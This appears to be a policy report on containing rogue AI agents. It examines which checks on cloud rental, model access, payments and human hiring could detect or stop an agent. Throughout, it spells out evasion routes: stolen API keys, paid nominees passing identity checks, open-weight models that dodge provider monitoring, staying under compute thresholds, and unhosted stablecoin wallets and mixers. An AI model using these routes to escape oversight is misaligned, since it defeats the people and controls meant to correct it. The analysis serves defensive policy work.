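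An agent could avoid this by rewording its files, or by dividing a suspicious job into harmless-looking parts and sending them to different providers. A harder problem for the provider is that most OpenClaw agents work for somebody. If a provider sees a request to find a cheaper server and move the agent's files there, it may not be able to tell from the request alone whether it came from a rogue agent or from one whose user wants to save money.

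Model providers can also check who their customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API, and it accepted each document for only one organisation every 90 days. Under that limit, one nominee can verify only about four organisations a year. An agent could instead avoid the check by using a stolen key, like the one taken from METR.

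The table shows what each supplier usually knows. Contracts and technical arrangements vary.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of an ordinary server | The account, payments, and which other services the server contacts | The agent's encrypted requests to a model | The controlling program |
| Cloud company renting out AI chips | The account, payments, number of chips, and hours of use | What the model on those chips is doing | The model, and every agent that relies on it |
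| Model provider | Every request and answer | What the agent does without the model | The use of its own models |

An ordinary host could look for servers that contact model providers very often. Many would belong to companies that have added a chatbot to their website.

### Open-weight models as a second supplier

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and several companies often sell access to the same one, so agents depend less on any single provider. An agent that loses its account with one company can send the same requests to another if it can get past the second company's identity check.

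The agent can also download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips, so that no model provider reads its requests. It loses some ability, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That loss matters if the agent is attempting something only the newest models can do, but may make little difference if it wants to write simple blog posts and pay its server bill. The agent is also unlikely to become dependent on a model provider again, because a developer can't recall a model's files after publishing them.

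Running its own model would be expensive for a single agent. MiniMax M2.5 has about 230 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 230 gigabytes, which fits on four Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the four cost $12 an hour, compared with about $1 an hour for using the model through a provider.

One agent therefore saves $11 an hour by buying its answers from a provider, which can read its requests. But four chips can serve many agents at once, so sharing a rented machine becomes cheaper when more than twelve copies run constantly. This gives a large group a financial reason to move to a supplier that can't read its requests, which would make the group harder to monitor.

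### The case for checking cloud customers

An agent that runs its own model still needs a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require such companies to verify their large customers, as banks already do. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to check a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

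In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) base their argument on a comparison between renting out computing power and selling chips. Once a chip has left the country, its seller can't take it back or control who uses it. A cloud company rents out computing power for a limited time and can cut a customer off whenever it likes. It also knows how much each customer uses, because it charges by the hour, and it can keep verifying users after they sign up. Heim and Egan think this verification has little effect on privacy because companies already collect usage records for billing.

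The checks would apply only above a threshold, set as a total number of computing operations. Chip-hours convert easily into operations, and a high threshold spares customers who aren't developing the most advanced models. Customers might stay under it by splitting their work between several clouds, a tactic known in banking as *structuring*. Heim and Egan suggest that cloud companies share information about customers approaching the threshold. The companies could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that appear on both of two lists without revealing the rest of either list. Heim and Egan also want the Commerce Department to collect regional totals for smaller customers every six months.

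Egan and Heim discuss rogue agents in a footnote to their original proposal. They imagine an AI that seeks more computing power to copy itself, much as a computer worm spreads, and say that cloud companies should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities.

The scheme fits this danger poorly. Egan and Heim focused mainly on AI development and left aside inference, which is what a rogue agent would rent chips for if it ran an existing model. The later comment covers some large-scale deployment but excludes cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips. Heim and Egan believe these services make up most of the cloud business, and an OpenClaw-style agent uses this kind of service. Comparing customer lists wouldn't help much either if the agent had a different nominee at each cloud provider, because no name would appear on two lists.

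Egan and Heim would also consider having large technology companies monitor and record the computing they do on their own machines. Later incidents support this idea, since a scheme limited to sales of computing would have missed the ones at OpenAI and at ROME's developers.

### The 2024 proposal

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Heim and Egan, the order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies by late January 2024. The companies would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, a requirement that initially covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their own customers.

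The department published its proposal on time. The central requirement was a *customer identification programme*. Each cloud company would work out whether a customer was American or foreign, and would collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment and similar details. American companies would have to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The reports on large training runs were a separate duty.

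This would have made it somewhat harder for a rogue agent to rent a server. The identification programme set no minimum amount of computing, so it would have covered even a foreign customer renting one cheap machine. But the full check would have applied only to foreign customers, so an agent with an American nominee would have avoided it. The training reports would have been irrelevant to an agent that only ran an existing model.

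The Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the training reports. The identification programme also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive that part. Until it does, American cloud companies seem to have no general duty to verify their customers. Many run some checks anyway, because they must avoid customers under American sanctions and they lose money to people who sign up with stolen cards.

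### The 2026 rule on remote access

A different American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of export control, the restrictions on which goods may go to which countries. Since 2009 the government had treated cloud computing as outside these controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could lawfully rent the same chip in another country.

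The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately not finding out.

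The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of computing speed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to a single data centre or to several linked data centres that share work. It also applies if a data centre buys its chips for other customers and later starts serving the restricted companies. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

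The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly, to find out whether the customer is Chinese. It doesn't concern AI systems acting for themselves, although a recent executive order changed the term "artificial intelligence" in earlier rules to "Super Intelligence" in the official text. A rogue agent has no headquarters or parent company, so it passes the check if its nominee is a small company in Portugal.

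Parts of the rule could still be useful for containment. It gives data centres a reason to find out who is behind the named account holder, and because it covers later changes, checking only at the start isn't enough. A government that wanted clouds to look for nominees could build on both features.

### How much hardware does a rogue agent need?

Even if the rule applied to rogue agents, they could stay far below its threshold of 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

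The four H100s that can run MiniMax M2.5 have a combined TPP of about 63,000, or half of one percent of the threshold. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is much larger, with about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the model but would leave little memory for running it, while sixteen would leave plenty.

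| What the agent runs | Chips | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4 H100s | 63,328 | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 16 H200s | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| A model ten times the size of Kimi K2 | 160 H200s | 2,533,120 | 21% |

A single data centre could host 47 installations of Kimi K2 without reaching the threshold, and each installation could serve many agents. Agents could also spread across data centres that aren't linked.

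The 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations is even further away. Sixteen H200s running constantly at full speed perform about 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about 100 years to reach it. The order also counted only operations used for training.

These thresholds could matter if an agent tried to grow. Training a successor to a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company would want to know who was paying for them. A threshold can limit how large an AI becomes in one place without affecting small agents. That may be a reasonable priority, since a single agent with a rented server can probably do less damage than an AI that can train better versions of itself.

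To catch small agents running on four H100s, the 2026 threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 190, and the checks would then also apply to university laboratories and small start-ups. The checks would still miss agents that buy model access from a provider, because those agents' own servers need no AI chips.

### Small clouds and resellers

Strict customer checks at the largest cloud companies also leave the rest of the market open. Resellers rent machines from a large cloud and rent them out again, often in smaller amounts. The large cloud sees one established business as its customer and may know nothing about the reseller's customers. Online marketplaces such as Vast.ai let the owners of spare machines rent them to strangers. Some companies resell access to models in the same way, so a model provider may be able to read an agent's requests without knowing whose account they came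 from.

A few services don't require an ordinary account. Conway Cloud, for example, sells servers to agents that pay in stablecoins from their own wallets. For an agent that already has the money, K at such a supplier is close to zero. The supplier can still measure the agent's usage and switch off its server. But if the supplier knows only the customer's wallet address, a ban achieves little, because an agent can create a new wallet in seconds and come back.

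Suppliers have some commercial reasons to be careful. For example, hosts that offer free servers often limit what new users can do, because free servers attract people who want to mine cryptocurrency. These limits protect a host from customers who cost it money, but not from a rogue agent that pays its bills.

Large suppliers could make small ones more careful. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had refused to supply "neoclouds", smaller clouds that specialise in AI chips, if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. The new rule allows such rentals below the threshold, but the sellers presumably found it easier to forbid them all than to check each cloud's total.

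*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports similar pressure from lenders. Banks have reportedly paused loans for some data centre projects with Chinese tenants, and the operators are trying to sell their chips. A government can't easily inspect hundreds of small clouds, but a small cloud without chips or loans has nothing to rent out. The same pressure might make small clouds check for nominees or refuse anonymous wallets. But sellers and banks would first need a reason to care about rogue agents, and no law currently gives them one.

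Chip controls also have a discouraging record. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, while an agent needs 16 to run Kimi K2. Controls that miss shipments on this scale probably won't keep every small or careless cloud from getting chips. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

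### Checking identity once and watching use

Most identity checks happen when a customer opens an account. They establish who signed up, but that person may be a nominee, or an agent may have since taken over the rented machine, as happened to Modal's customer.

Watching how customers use a service can catch some of what the first check misses. It also makes the first check more effective, because an agent that loses its account has to pass the check again. Suppose a supplier has a chance m of detecting and removing the agent in any week. An account then lasts 1/m weeks on average. If opening each account costs K, the agent pays an average of K × m a week to keep its access, on top of the normal price.

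| Cost of passing the check (K) | 5% chance of removal each week | 50% chance of removal each week |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2.50 a week | $25 a week |
| $300 | $15 a week | $150 a week |

Running MiniMax M2.5 all week through a provider costs about $168. A strict identity check with weak monitoring adds $15, which an agent with any income could probably afford. Good monitoring with a weak check adds $25. A strict check and good monitoring together add $150, nearly doubling the agent's costs. In Qu and colleagues' race, the identity check limits how fast the agent can start new copies, and monitoring helps others remove them faster.

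Because rogue agents are rare, even an accurate monitoring system can flag far more honest customers than agents. Identity checks mostly avoid this problem. In a cloud with a million customers, ten of them rogue agents, a detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag nine agents and about 10,000 honest customers. Closing every flagged account would cut off more than 1,100 honest customers for each agent caught.

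The provider could instead ask flagged customers for more proof, such as a video call with the person named on the account. The call would take an honest customer a few minutes, but a rogue agent would need its nominee to appear and explain what the machines are for. A nominee who had sold a passport scan for $50 might refuse or ask for more money. Customers who pass every month could face fewer checks, although a patient agent could then qualify for fewer checks too.

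A cloud provider's usage records are good for detecting large training runs, and Heim and Egan included an appendix on how to spot them. The records are much less useful for detecting a rogue agent, because a model that serves a dozen agents uses chips in much the same way as one that answers questions for a shop. The provider could learn more by looking inside the rented machine, but customers pay for privacy, and some chips can encrypt their memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The model provider has the most informative records, but it is also the supplier that a growing group of agents has most reason to leave.

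Removing an agent from one supplier may not stop it permanently. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, but it was spreading again before the end of the year. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it. An agent that fits in 50 kilobytes could cheaply store its files in many places, but at least one working copy, or a person, would have to start it again.

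## What can payment systems see and stop?

An agent that rents a server has to pay for it, and the companies that move the money can notice the agent and refuse the payment. How much these companies learn depends on how the agent pays. To buy $20 of server time, it could enter its user's card number, use a payment credential that its user has approved with a spending limit, or pay in stablecoins from a wallet it controls.

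### Paying with a user's card

The agent fills in the payment form on the seller's website, as a person would. The seller sees the cardholder's name and usually a billing address. The bank that issued the card knows more, because it verified the cardholder's identity before opening the account. The seller, its payment processor, the card network and the bank can each refuse the payment, but they may not know that an agent filled in the form.

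A cardholder can dispute a charge after it goes through. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so banks and sellers bear most of the cost of fraud and have a reason to look for unusual spending. Whether a charge was unauthorised is less clear when the user gave the agent the card and the agent misunderstood its instructions.

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that launched in September 2026, make purchases through whatever accounts their users connect, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). If a Dot buys something from a shop where its user has saved a card, the bank may see an ordinary purchase by a regular customer. The user can stop the Dot's spending by disconnecting the account.

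A rogue agent would need a nominee's card or a stolen one. Either could give it access to the card's whole credit limit, even if its first purchase was for $20.

### Paying within a signed limit

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with some of these problems. According to AP2's documentation, existing payment systems are designed for a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent clicks instead, the seller can't tell whether the user authorised the purchase, and it's unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

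The protocol records the user's authorisation in signed digital documents called *mandates*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. An *open* mandate sets limits before the agent chooses a purchase, and a *closed* mandate approves one order.

For the $20 purchase, the agent drafts open mandates that let it spend up to $20 on server time. The user reads the limits and signs the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software instead of an AI. The mandates include the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.

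The agent then finds a server, and the seller signs a description of the order and its price. The agent creates two closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key, so the user doesn't need to be present. Both mandates contain a code calculated from the signed order. If anyone changes the order, the code no longer matches.

The seller confirms that the order fits the user's limits. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment mandate before releasing a credential. The seller's payment processor then confirms that the credential is for this order. Any of the three can refuse, and the agent gets a signed receipt either way.

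AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so these checks must run in ordinary code even if a company uses an AI for the rest of its work. One rule is weaker because it depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent may not use an open mandate for a second order unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. A dishonest agent could ignore this rule and send the same $20 approval to two sellers. The credential provider is well placed to catch this because it receives both payment mandates.

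A signed spending limit works best against an agent that exceeds its user's instructions. An agent with a company card could open a second cloud account to meet a deadline, but an agent with a $20 mandate for one server couldn't pay for the second account. The limit also makes theft less profitable, since a thief who steals both the mandate and the agent's key gets at most $20 unless the payment companies fail to notice repeated use.

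The mandates and receipts also provide evidence in a dispute, because they show what the user approved and what the agent bought. The payment method still determines whether anyone can reverse the payment. With a card, the user can dispute the charge as usual.

AP2 does much less against a rogue agent with a willing nominee, because the nominee can sign the mandate. The specification also allows agent providers on a trusted list to sign in place of the user, and the check is then only as reliable as that list.

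### Paying from a wallet

The third route uses x402, the protocol through which an Automaton pays for its servers. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed it and named it after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused for decades. The flow in Coinbase's *x402* has twelve steps, which reduce to six:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for something, in this case $20 of server time.
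2. The server answers with the 402 code, the price, the tokens it accepts and the wallet address to pay.
3. The agent picks one of the payment options and signs an authorisation with its wallet's private key.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The seller checks the authorisation, or has a company called a *facilitator* check it.
6. The seller does the work. The seller or the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, the shared public ledger that records who holds the tokens. Once the ledger confirms the payment, the agent receives what it bought.

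The "proof of payment" in the repeated request is a signed permission to collect the money. According to x402's technical specification, it contains the payer's wallet address, the recipient's address, the amount, the times when it becomes valid and expires, and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. It has no field for a name. In the specification's example, the permission lasts 65 seconds.

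The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the wallet holds enough tokens, the amount covers the price, the permission hasn't expired, the details match the seller's request, and a simulated transfer succeeds. An agent with $20 and a working key passes all six checks. Cloudflare explains to developers that the buyer needs only a wallet and doesn't have to manage accounts or passwords.

Nobody can dispute a token payment afterwards as a cardholder can dispute a charge, but the seller can choose to refund it, and the company that issued the tokens can sometimes freeze or replace them. The agent also has no bank to complain to if the seller takes the money and delivers nothing. It can limit this risk by buying server time one hour at a time.

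The table summarises the three routes. The middle column assumes that the limited credential draws on a card.

| | User's card | Credential with a signed limit | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the payer's identity | The bank, and usually the seller | The credential provider and the bank | Possibly nobody |
| Who can refuse | Seller, processor, card network, bank | The same four, plus the credential provider | Seller, facilitator, token issuer |
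| Can the payment be reversed? | Yes, through a dispute | Yes, with better evidence of what the user approved | Only by a voluntary refund or the issuer's intervention |

x402's developers reported that the protocol handled more than 100 million payments within months of its launch in May 2025, including payments by agents buying computing power. That is a lot of payments but perhaps not much money. At one cent each, the price in the specification's example, they would total $1 million.

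### Who can stop a stablecoin payment

**The issuer** has the most direct control. A stablecoin usually runs on a *smart contract*, a program stored on the blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer can often program this contract to ban an address, which freezes any tokens there. The issuer can also permanently remove ("burn") tokens and issue the same amount to someone else, such as a fraud victim.

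American law will soon require this ability. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has issued rules on reserves, redemption and custody that start the same day, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The rules on money laundering and sanctions are separate.

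Two Treasury offices, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), proposed those rules in April 2026. Their *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) distinguishes the *primary market*, where an issuer deals directly with a customer, from the *secondary market*, where other people trade or spend the tokens. The agent's $20 purchase belongs to the secondary market.

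An issuer would have to investigate its direct customers and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. It wouldn't have to do either for strangers who later spend its tokens, but it would have to be able to freeze their tokens, and to do so when a court order or sanctions law requires it. Sanctions law can penalise even an issuer that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person.

FinCEN proposed exempting the secondary market from reporting, even though it believes most crime involving stablecoins happens there. It reasoned that issuers would have to monitor transfers worldwide and would often see little more than wallet addresses, so their reports would be poor. A second proposal, in June, took the same approach to identity checks. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies provisionally rejected checks on every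 holder as unfeasible.

A rogue agent could therefore hold a regulated stablecoin without the issuer asking who it is. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) doubts that issuers could always recognise a sanctioned person whose wallet address isn't on the government's list. A rogue agent would be harder to recognise, since no such list exists for rogue agents.

However, the government can target a wallet without knowing who owns it. Under the proposal, an order must identify the tokens or account with reasonable precision, and a wallet address is enough. In 2025 the Justice Department brought *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, with the money itself as the defendant (USDT is a stablecoin issued by Tether). A court could presumably handle a rogue agent's wallet the same way, without settling whether an AI can own anything.

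The government would still need a legal reason for a freeze, such as evidence that the money came from fraud. The proposal doesn't require issuers to decide for themselves whether a transaction is illegal. If an agent earned its tokens by writing blog posts and spent them on a server, there might be no legal grounds to freeze them.

**Exchanges**, where people convert tokens into bank money, have to identify their customers in many countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for preventing money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) urges countries to fully apply Recommendation 15, which extends anti-money-laundering duties, such as identifying customers and reporting suspicious activity, to exchanges, stablecoin issuers and similar businesses. Under the "Travel Rule", businesses that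 transfer tokens must also pass on information about the sender and recipient.

In the United States, this last duty mostly applies only to payments of $3,000 or more. FinCEN proposed in 2020 to lower the threshold for cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement explicitly to cryptocurrency, but Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the agency has withdrawn the plan. In any case, a payment from the agent's own wallet to the seller's doesn't pass through an exchange. An exchange might see the tokens earlier, when somebody bought them, or later, when the seller converts them into dollars.

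Exchanges can also influence which tokens are useful. The GENIUS Act lets them sell Americans a payment stablecoin only if its issuer is approved, or is a foreign issuer that meets certain conditions, including the ability to obey orders to freeze tokens. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would extend liability under the act to exchanges.

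**The facilitator** relays the payment. It can refuse payments from a suspicious wallet, but it can't keep or redirect the money, because the agent's signature covers only a transfer to the seller. It isn't clear that a facilitator has anti-money-laundering duties, since it never holds customers' funds. Sellers can also switch facilitators or submit payments to the blockchain themselves. Coinbase lists "permissionless" among the protocol's goals, meaning nobody needs approval to join. But Coinbase also runs a public facilitator that Cloudflare uses in all its examples, and if most sellers follow those examples, that facilitator could become a chokepoint in practice.

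**The seller** can refuse anyone. American anti-money-laundering rules apply mainly to financial businesses, so an ordinary seller of server time usually doesn't have to identify its customers, although it must obey sanctions. The x402 specification lets sellers offer better terms to buyers who sign in. One sign-in method uses the wallet's own key, so it proves only that the same wallet has come back.

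### Does a wallet remove the identity check?

It does at the moment of purchase, because nobody has to approve a new wallet and K is close to zero. FATF calls direct payments between *unhosted wallets*, which users control without a company in between, a key vulnerability because no business with anti-money-laundering duties takes part.

The usual reply is that crypto wallets are easier to trace than cards, because anyone can read the blockchain, while banks keep card records private. If a host finds that a rogue agent rented one of its servers, it can publish the wallet address, and investigators can see every other payment to or from it. Payments to other hosts could lead them to the agent's copies. Payments into the wallet could lead them to whoever supplied its first tokens, and if those came from an exchange, the exchange should have a verified name on file.

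The agent can create new wallets, but it has to fund them, and those transfers appear on the ledger too. It could hide the connection between wallets by using services that mix many people's tokens or by moving its money between blockchains, where FATF warns that issuers may find it hard to keep control. Each step adds fees and may draw attention.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, which gives investigators a way to act on what they find. TRM Labs' *What the GENIUS Act PPSI Rule Means for Stablecoin Issuers* reports that the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which TRM Labs runs with Tether and the blockchain network Tron, froze 450 million USDT (about $450 million) between August 2024 and April 2026, or $22 million a month. A separate network for tracking illicit funds had disrupted more than $87 million by May 2026. In their proposal, FinCEN and OFAC also cite a $61 million seizure by American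 prosecutors in February 2026.

These sums are large for law enforcement but small compared with the stablecoin market. FATF puts the total value of stablecoins at more than $300 billion, so the T3 unit froze at most 0.15% of that in 20 months. This percentage doesn't measure how much crime the unit missed, because most stablecoins have nothing to do with crime. The figures come mainly from large frauds and laundering networks, so they provide little evidence that anyone would notice an agent with $900 in its wallet.

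A freeze hurts an agent that keeps savings. If its wallet holds B dollars and the chance of a freeze in any week is f, it loses f × B a week on average. With $900 and a 2% chance, that is $18 a week. Splitting the money among nine wallets leaves the average loss the same but makes the agent much less likely to lose everything at once, unless the ledger shows that the wallets belong together. The agent could also keep less money, but then a few failed jobs in a row might bankrupt it.

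Some criminals have responded by avoiding tokens that an issuer can freeze. 21 Analytics, which sells compliance software, describes a case from FATF's latest annual update in which a Cambodian financial conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin after another issuer froze more than $29 million. Other stablecoins run largely on automatic programs and may have no central company that can freeze funds.

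But a token is useful only if a seller accepts it. If hosts want well-known stablecoins or bank money, the agent has to convert its tokens first, and an exchange may then ask for identification. FATF has found cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and never converted them, but it has little data on how common this is. An agent can already rent servers from Conway Cloud without using an exchange. Exchanges lose influence over agents as more sellers accept stablecoins.

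A wallet postpones the identity check. A bank asks who a card customer is before any money moves, but investigators ask who is behind a wallet only after something has made them suspicious, and by then the agent may have run for weeks. This works reasonably well against an agent that commits fraud, because a victim will complain, but badly against one that pays its bills and gives nobody a reason to complain.

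### Which controls ask whether the payer is an AI?

Almost none do. Most payment controls try to establish whether a person authorised the payment or whether the money is connected to crime.

| Control | What it checks | Does it ask about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Card approval | Whether the card is valid and the spending looks normal | No |
| AP2 mandate | Whether the user approved the purchase | Yes, if the agent uses AP2 |
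| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is making the request | Yes, if the agent takes part |
| x402 facilitator | Whether the signed payment will go through | No |
| Exchange's identity check | Who the customer is | Not directly, though an AI without a nominee may fail |
| Stablecoin issuer's freeze | Whether an order or sanctions rule covers the tokens | No |

Banks and card networks can see from AP2's payment mandate that an agent is involved and whether a human was present, according to PayPal. The mandate doesn't establish the agent's identity. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent by adding a signed identity to its requests to a website, according to Eco, a stablecoin company.

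Both systems depend on agents identifying themselves. An honest agent has a reason to do so because sellers may otherwise block it as a bot. A rogue agent can use an ordinary card form or a wallet without disclosing that it's an AI. As more people use agents such as Dots, sellers will also learn less from knowing that a payer is an AI, because most such payers will be legitimate. They would learn more by asking whether a person is accountable for the agent.

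AP2's developers have published sample code for an agent that pays through x402 within limits set by a mandate its user has signed. If a host accepted stablecoins only with such a mandate, a rogue agent would need a nominee to sign one before it could rent a server there. If the host also required small limits and early expiry dates, the nominee would have to keep signing new mandates, which is harder to arrange than a single passport scan.

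## What can hiring platforms see and stop?

An agent with money and a server still can't collect a parcel, sign a lease or appear on a video call. Hiring a person can give it a physical presence in a particular place, a skill it lacks, or a legal identity. Hired skill is becoming less valuable to agents as they do more specialist work themselves. Legal identity matters most for containment, because a nominee can pass the identity checks that other suppliers require for cloud, payment and model accounts. A hiring platform where nominees are cheap therefore lowers K, the cost of getting past an identity check, at all of those suppliers.

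### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

RentAHuman offers agents a software package with commands for hiring people, and Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the guide to it. An agent can register with just a name and an email address, or link itself to a human operator's account. It then contacts a worker directly or posts a public listing, called a bounty. One sample listing offers $35 to someone with valid ID for collecting a parcel from a post office. People apply, and the agent accepts one applicant, or up to 500 for a larger job.

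The platform holds the client's money in *escrow* until the work is finished. In the guide's example of a direct hire, a photographer has until 1 April to deliver $200 worth of pictures, and the platform releases the money on 3 April if the agent has done nothing by then. An agent that dislikes the pictures can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the case. A rogue agent has good reason to avoid that review, so a worker who guessed that the client was a rogue agent could deliver poor work and probably still get paid.

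The platform learns very little about the client at sign-up. Each agent has a cryptographic key, which proves that the same agent has returned but not who runs it, and one agent can create several identities. Payment is a bigger obstacle. Standard accounts get a link to a Stripe payment page, so the agent needs a card or someone willing to pay. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* also lists a stablecoin as a way to fund the escrow, which might let an agent with its own wallet do without the card.

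Platforms can check workers more strictly than clients. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer, tried to sign up from Iran, and the site replied during registration that its jobs weren't available there. Sanctions give a platform a reason to check where its payments go, but no comparable rule requires it to check whether a client is a rogue agent.

Workers also know less about their clients than the platform does. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings public on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Server-assigned account numbers showed that 99 of them had come through software channels rather than the website, but the client-type field read "human" for 300 of the 303, including all 99. RentAHuman could easily correct this label. Even then, it wouldn't reliably identify AIs, because people can use the software channels too, and an agent can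 operate the website through a browser.

### How many jobs get done

RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, which probably overstates the number of available workers. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) recounts an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which the researcher Christopher Helm downloaded the site's data in February. More than 400,000 of the roughly 500,000 profiles were duplicates. According to TechStory, co-founder Alexander Liteplo has acknowledged that sign-up figures may include duplicates.

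Helm also found that every profile showed zero "Total Bookings". Artificial Studio, a second-hand source that sells AI tools, concludes that nobody had completed a job through the site. Mehta and Deshkumar's data from the same month suggest a small number rather than none. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, and clients had filled 295 places (2.4%) on one count and only 0.8% on another. Both findings may be right, because an agent can book a person directly or hire through a listing, and hires made through a listing may not count as bookings.

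Even the higher count overstates how much useful work agents got. Nine listings, mostly social-media campaigns, accounted for two thirds of the filled places. Clients had marked 37 listings as completed, but only two of those recorded a worker.

The median listing drew 29 applications, so a shortage of willing workers doesn't explain this. Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him and he earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot as proof. Escrow protects only workers whom a client has formally hired, and this client never accepted the application, so it never owed any money.

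The later evidence covers listings rather than completed work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. More than half were already cancelled. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 real tasks, nearly half of which required physical action. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the client, and those labels used 20 different names. This count can't be compared directly with the 99 listings in February because the labels are partly self-reported.

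The company has found some customers since then. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by its investor Y Combinator, mentions data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by an AI. Two competitors have done worse. When YeckehZaare checked them again in August, one had no open listings and the other had four. An agent can therefore order human labour, but it can't yet rely on getting it.

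### What a nominee costs

Some of the February listings advertised a price for what a rogue agent would most want to buy. The table gives examples from Mehta and Deshkumar.

| What the client wanted | Advertised pay | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| New email and internet phone accounts | $12 to $15 per worker | 87 for one listing, 8 for another |
| A verified account with a financial company | $150 | 35 |
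| Somebody to pose as another engineer in job interviews and daily meetings | $60 an hour for about 30 hours | 72 for a related listing |
| Registration with a cryptocurrency exchange, including its identity check | $3 to $5 in tokens | Not reported |

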